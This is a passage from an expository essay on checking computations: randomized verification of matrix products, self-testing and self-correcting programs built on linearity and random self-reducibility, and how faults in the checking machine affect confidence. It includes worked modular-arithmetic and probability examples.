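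Until recently, nobody could show that this test takes fewer steps than multiplying. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the work of multiplication from n³ to about n^2.81 steps. Later methods brought it down to about n^2.37, and many researchers expected the true figure to be close to n². If so, the test would have had no lasting advantage. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that takes about n^2.25 steps, and released a proof in November that no method can bring the power of n below 2.25. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out an explicit algorithm for the method. OpenAI also wrote the lower bound in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, for methods that add, subtract and multiply. The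 theorem in OpenAI's paper also allows division and applies to tables of every size. It shows that any circuit for the task needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Earlier lower bounds were only fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n².

By this result, checking the product of two large tables in this way takes less work than computing it by any method. The advantage over the best possible method grows slowly, as the fourth root of n. For n = 10,000, n² is 100 million and n^2.25 is a billion. The saving is far larger compared with the ordinary method, which would take n³, or a trillion, multiplications.

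The test assumes nothing about how many entries are wrong or why, but the random digits must be independent of the errors. If we always used the column (1, 0), the wrong product in the example would pass every time, and someone who knew our digits in advance could construct a wrong product that passes. Randomness also makes the test fast, because the fastest known way to check a product without it is to multiply again.

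Mascagni, Ji and Li consider such tests especially important for very large tables and for computers prone to "soft errors", which are temporary hardware faults. They replace the coin tosses with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A wrong product would then have no chance of passing even one trial if the arithmetic were exact, but real computers round their numbers.

### Right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong

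When a checker rejects a table, we still don't have the product. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to get correct answers from a faulty program without repairing or even reading it.

Suppose that a program P computes a function f correctly for most inputs but not all. If it is wrong about a certain input x, running it on x again is no use, because it will give the same wrong answer every time. But suppose f is linear, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Then we can choose a random input r and compute

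P(x + r) − P(r)

If P is correct on both x + r and r, this equals f(x) + f(r) − f(r), which is f(x). P doesn't need to be correct on x.

For example, let f(x) be the remainder when we divide x by 7, with inputs from 0 to 699. Inputs wrap around to 0 after 699, and remainders wrap around to 0 after 6. The remainder of 100 is 2, but P always returns 3. If the random number is 250, we instead run P on 100 + 250 = 350 and on 250. It correctly returns 0 and 5. Subtracting gives 0 − 5 = −5, and adding 7 gives 2.

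Let δ be the proportion of inputs that P gets wrong. Since r is random, the chance that P is wrong about r is δ. The number x + r is also equally likely to be any input, so the chance that P is wrong about it is also δ. The two errors may not be independent, since the inputs always differ by x, but the chance of at least one is at most 2δ. If P is wrong about 1 input in 100, each attempt fails at most 2 per cent of the time. The majority answer from five attempts with fresh random numbers is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

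*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) considers a much worse program, which is wrong on one input in five. Each attempt then fails at most two times in five, so the majority answer will still be right given enough attempts, though it takes about 130 to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1 per cent. Once P is wrong on a quarter of its inputs, the guarantee no longer holds, because an attempt could fail half the time.

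This method requires that P's errors are rare enough and that P's answer to one question doesn't depend on what else we ask it. Unlike von Neumann's voting, it doesn't require the errors to be independent. They can be completely systematic, as bugs are, because the random r determines whether a given attempt runs into one.

We must also be able to recover the function's value at any input from its values at random inputs, a property that Feigenbaum et al. call random self-reducibility. Multiplication has this property because we can split each factor into two random parts, use P to compute the four products of those parts, and add them up with a correction for numbers that went past the end of the range. Each attempt uses P four times, so its chance of failure is at most 4δ. If P is wrong on at most one input in 16, 166 attempts are enough to make the chance of a wrong result less than one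 in a million.

### Finding out whether the program is mostly right

All this is useful only if we know that P is right about most inputs. Rubinfeld and her colleagues test this by comparing P's answers with one another. Their tester picks random numbers x and y and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). Comparing P with a second program isn't a safe alternative. Warmbrand warns that the second program's author is likely to have made the same common mistake.

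This test isn't enough by itself, because a program that always prints 0 passes every time (0 = 0 + 0), and so does one that always doubles the correct remainder. Such programs are like PA*, whose theorems never contradict one another although some are false. The tester therefore also checks a fact specific to remainders, that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the answer (with 7 counting as 0). Both programs fail this second test. A program that nearly always passes both tests must be right about most inputs.

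Warmbrand's tester for multiplication with remainders will almost certainly pass a program that is wrong on at most 1 input in 864, and fail one that is wrong on at least 1 in 16. Between those error rates, it may do either. A program that is wrong too often for the corrector to work will therefore almost certainly fail the test.

The tester and the corrector must also meet two conditions on running time. Their total time, including the time P takes to answer their questions, can be at most a fixed multiple of P's own. Excluding the time P takes, they must be faster than any correct program for f. The second condition prevents them from computing f themselves, so nobody can copy P's method into the checker along with its bugs. It also makes the checker simpler than what it checks. The corrector does a few additions and subtractions, and those have to be right. The method therefore can't help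 the bookkeeper with her sum, because she would need to add correctly to use it.

### Faults in the checker

Von Neumann allowed for failures in the checking parts, but Freivalds's test and the self-correcting programs depend on the checker working. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the products we receive is wrong, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that our testing machine has a hidden fault that makes it accept everything. If a product passes 20 trials, the chance that it is wrong is about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the hidden fault, so another 20 trials on the same machine would hardly reduce it. A second machine with the same chance of a similar but independent fault would bring the figure down to about one in ten billion, but a copy of the first machine might have the same fault and add nothing.

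We can also test the machine with little computation by changing one entry in a product table it has accepted and running 20 trials on the result. A machine that accepts everything will accept the altered table, while a working machine will almost certainly reject it. If it rejects the table, we can rule out the hidden fault and be more confident of every product the machine has accepted while in that condition, whereas Hume's reasoning implies that a check on a check should make us less confident.
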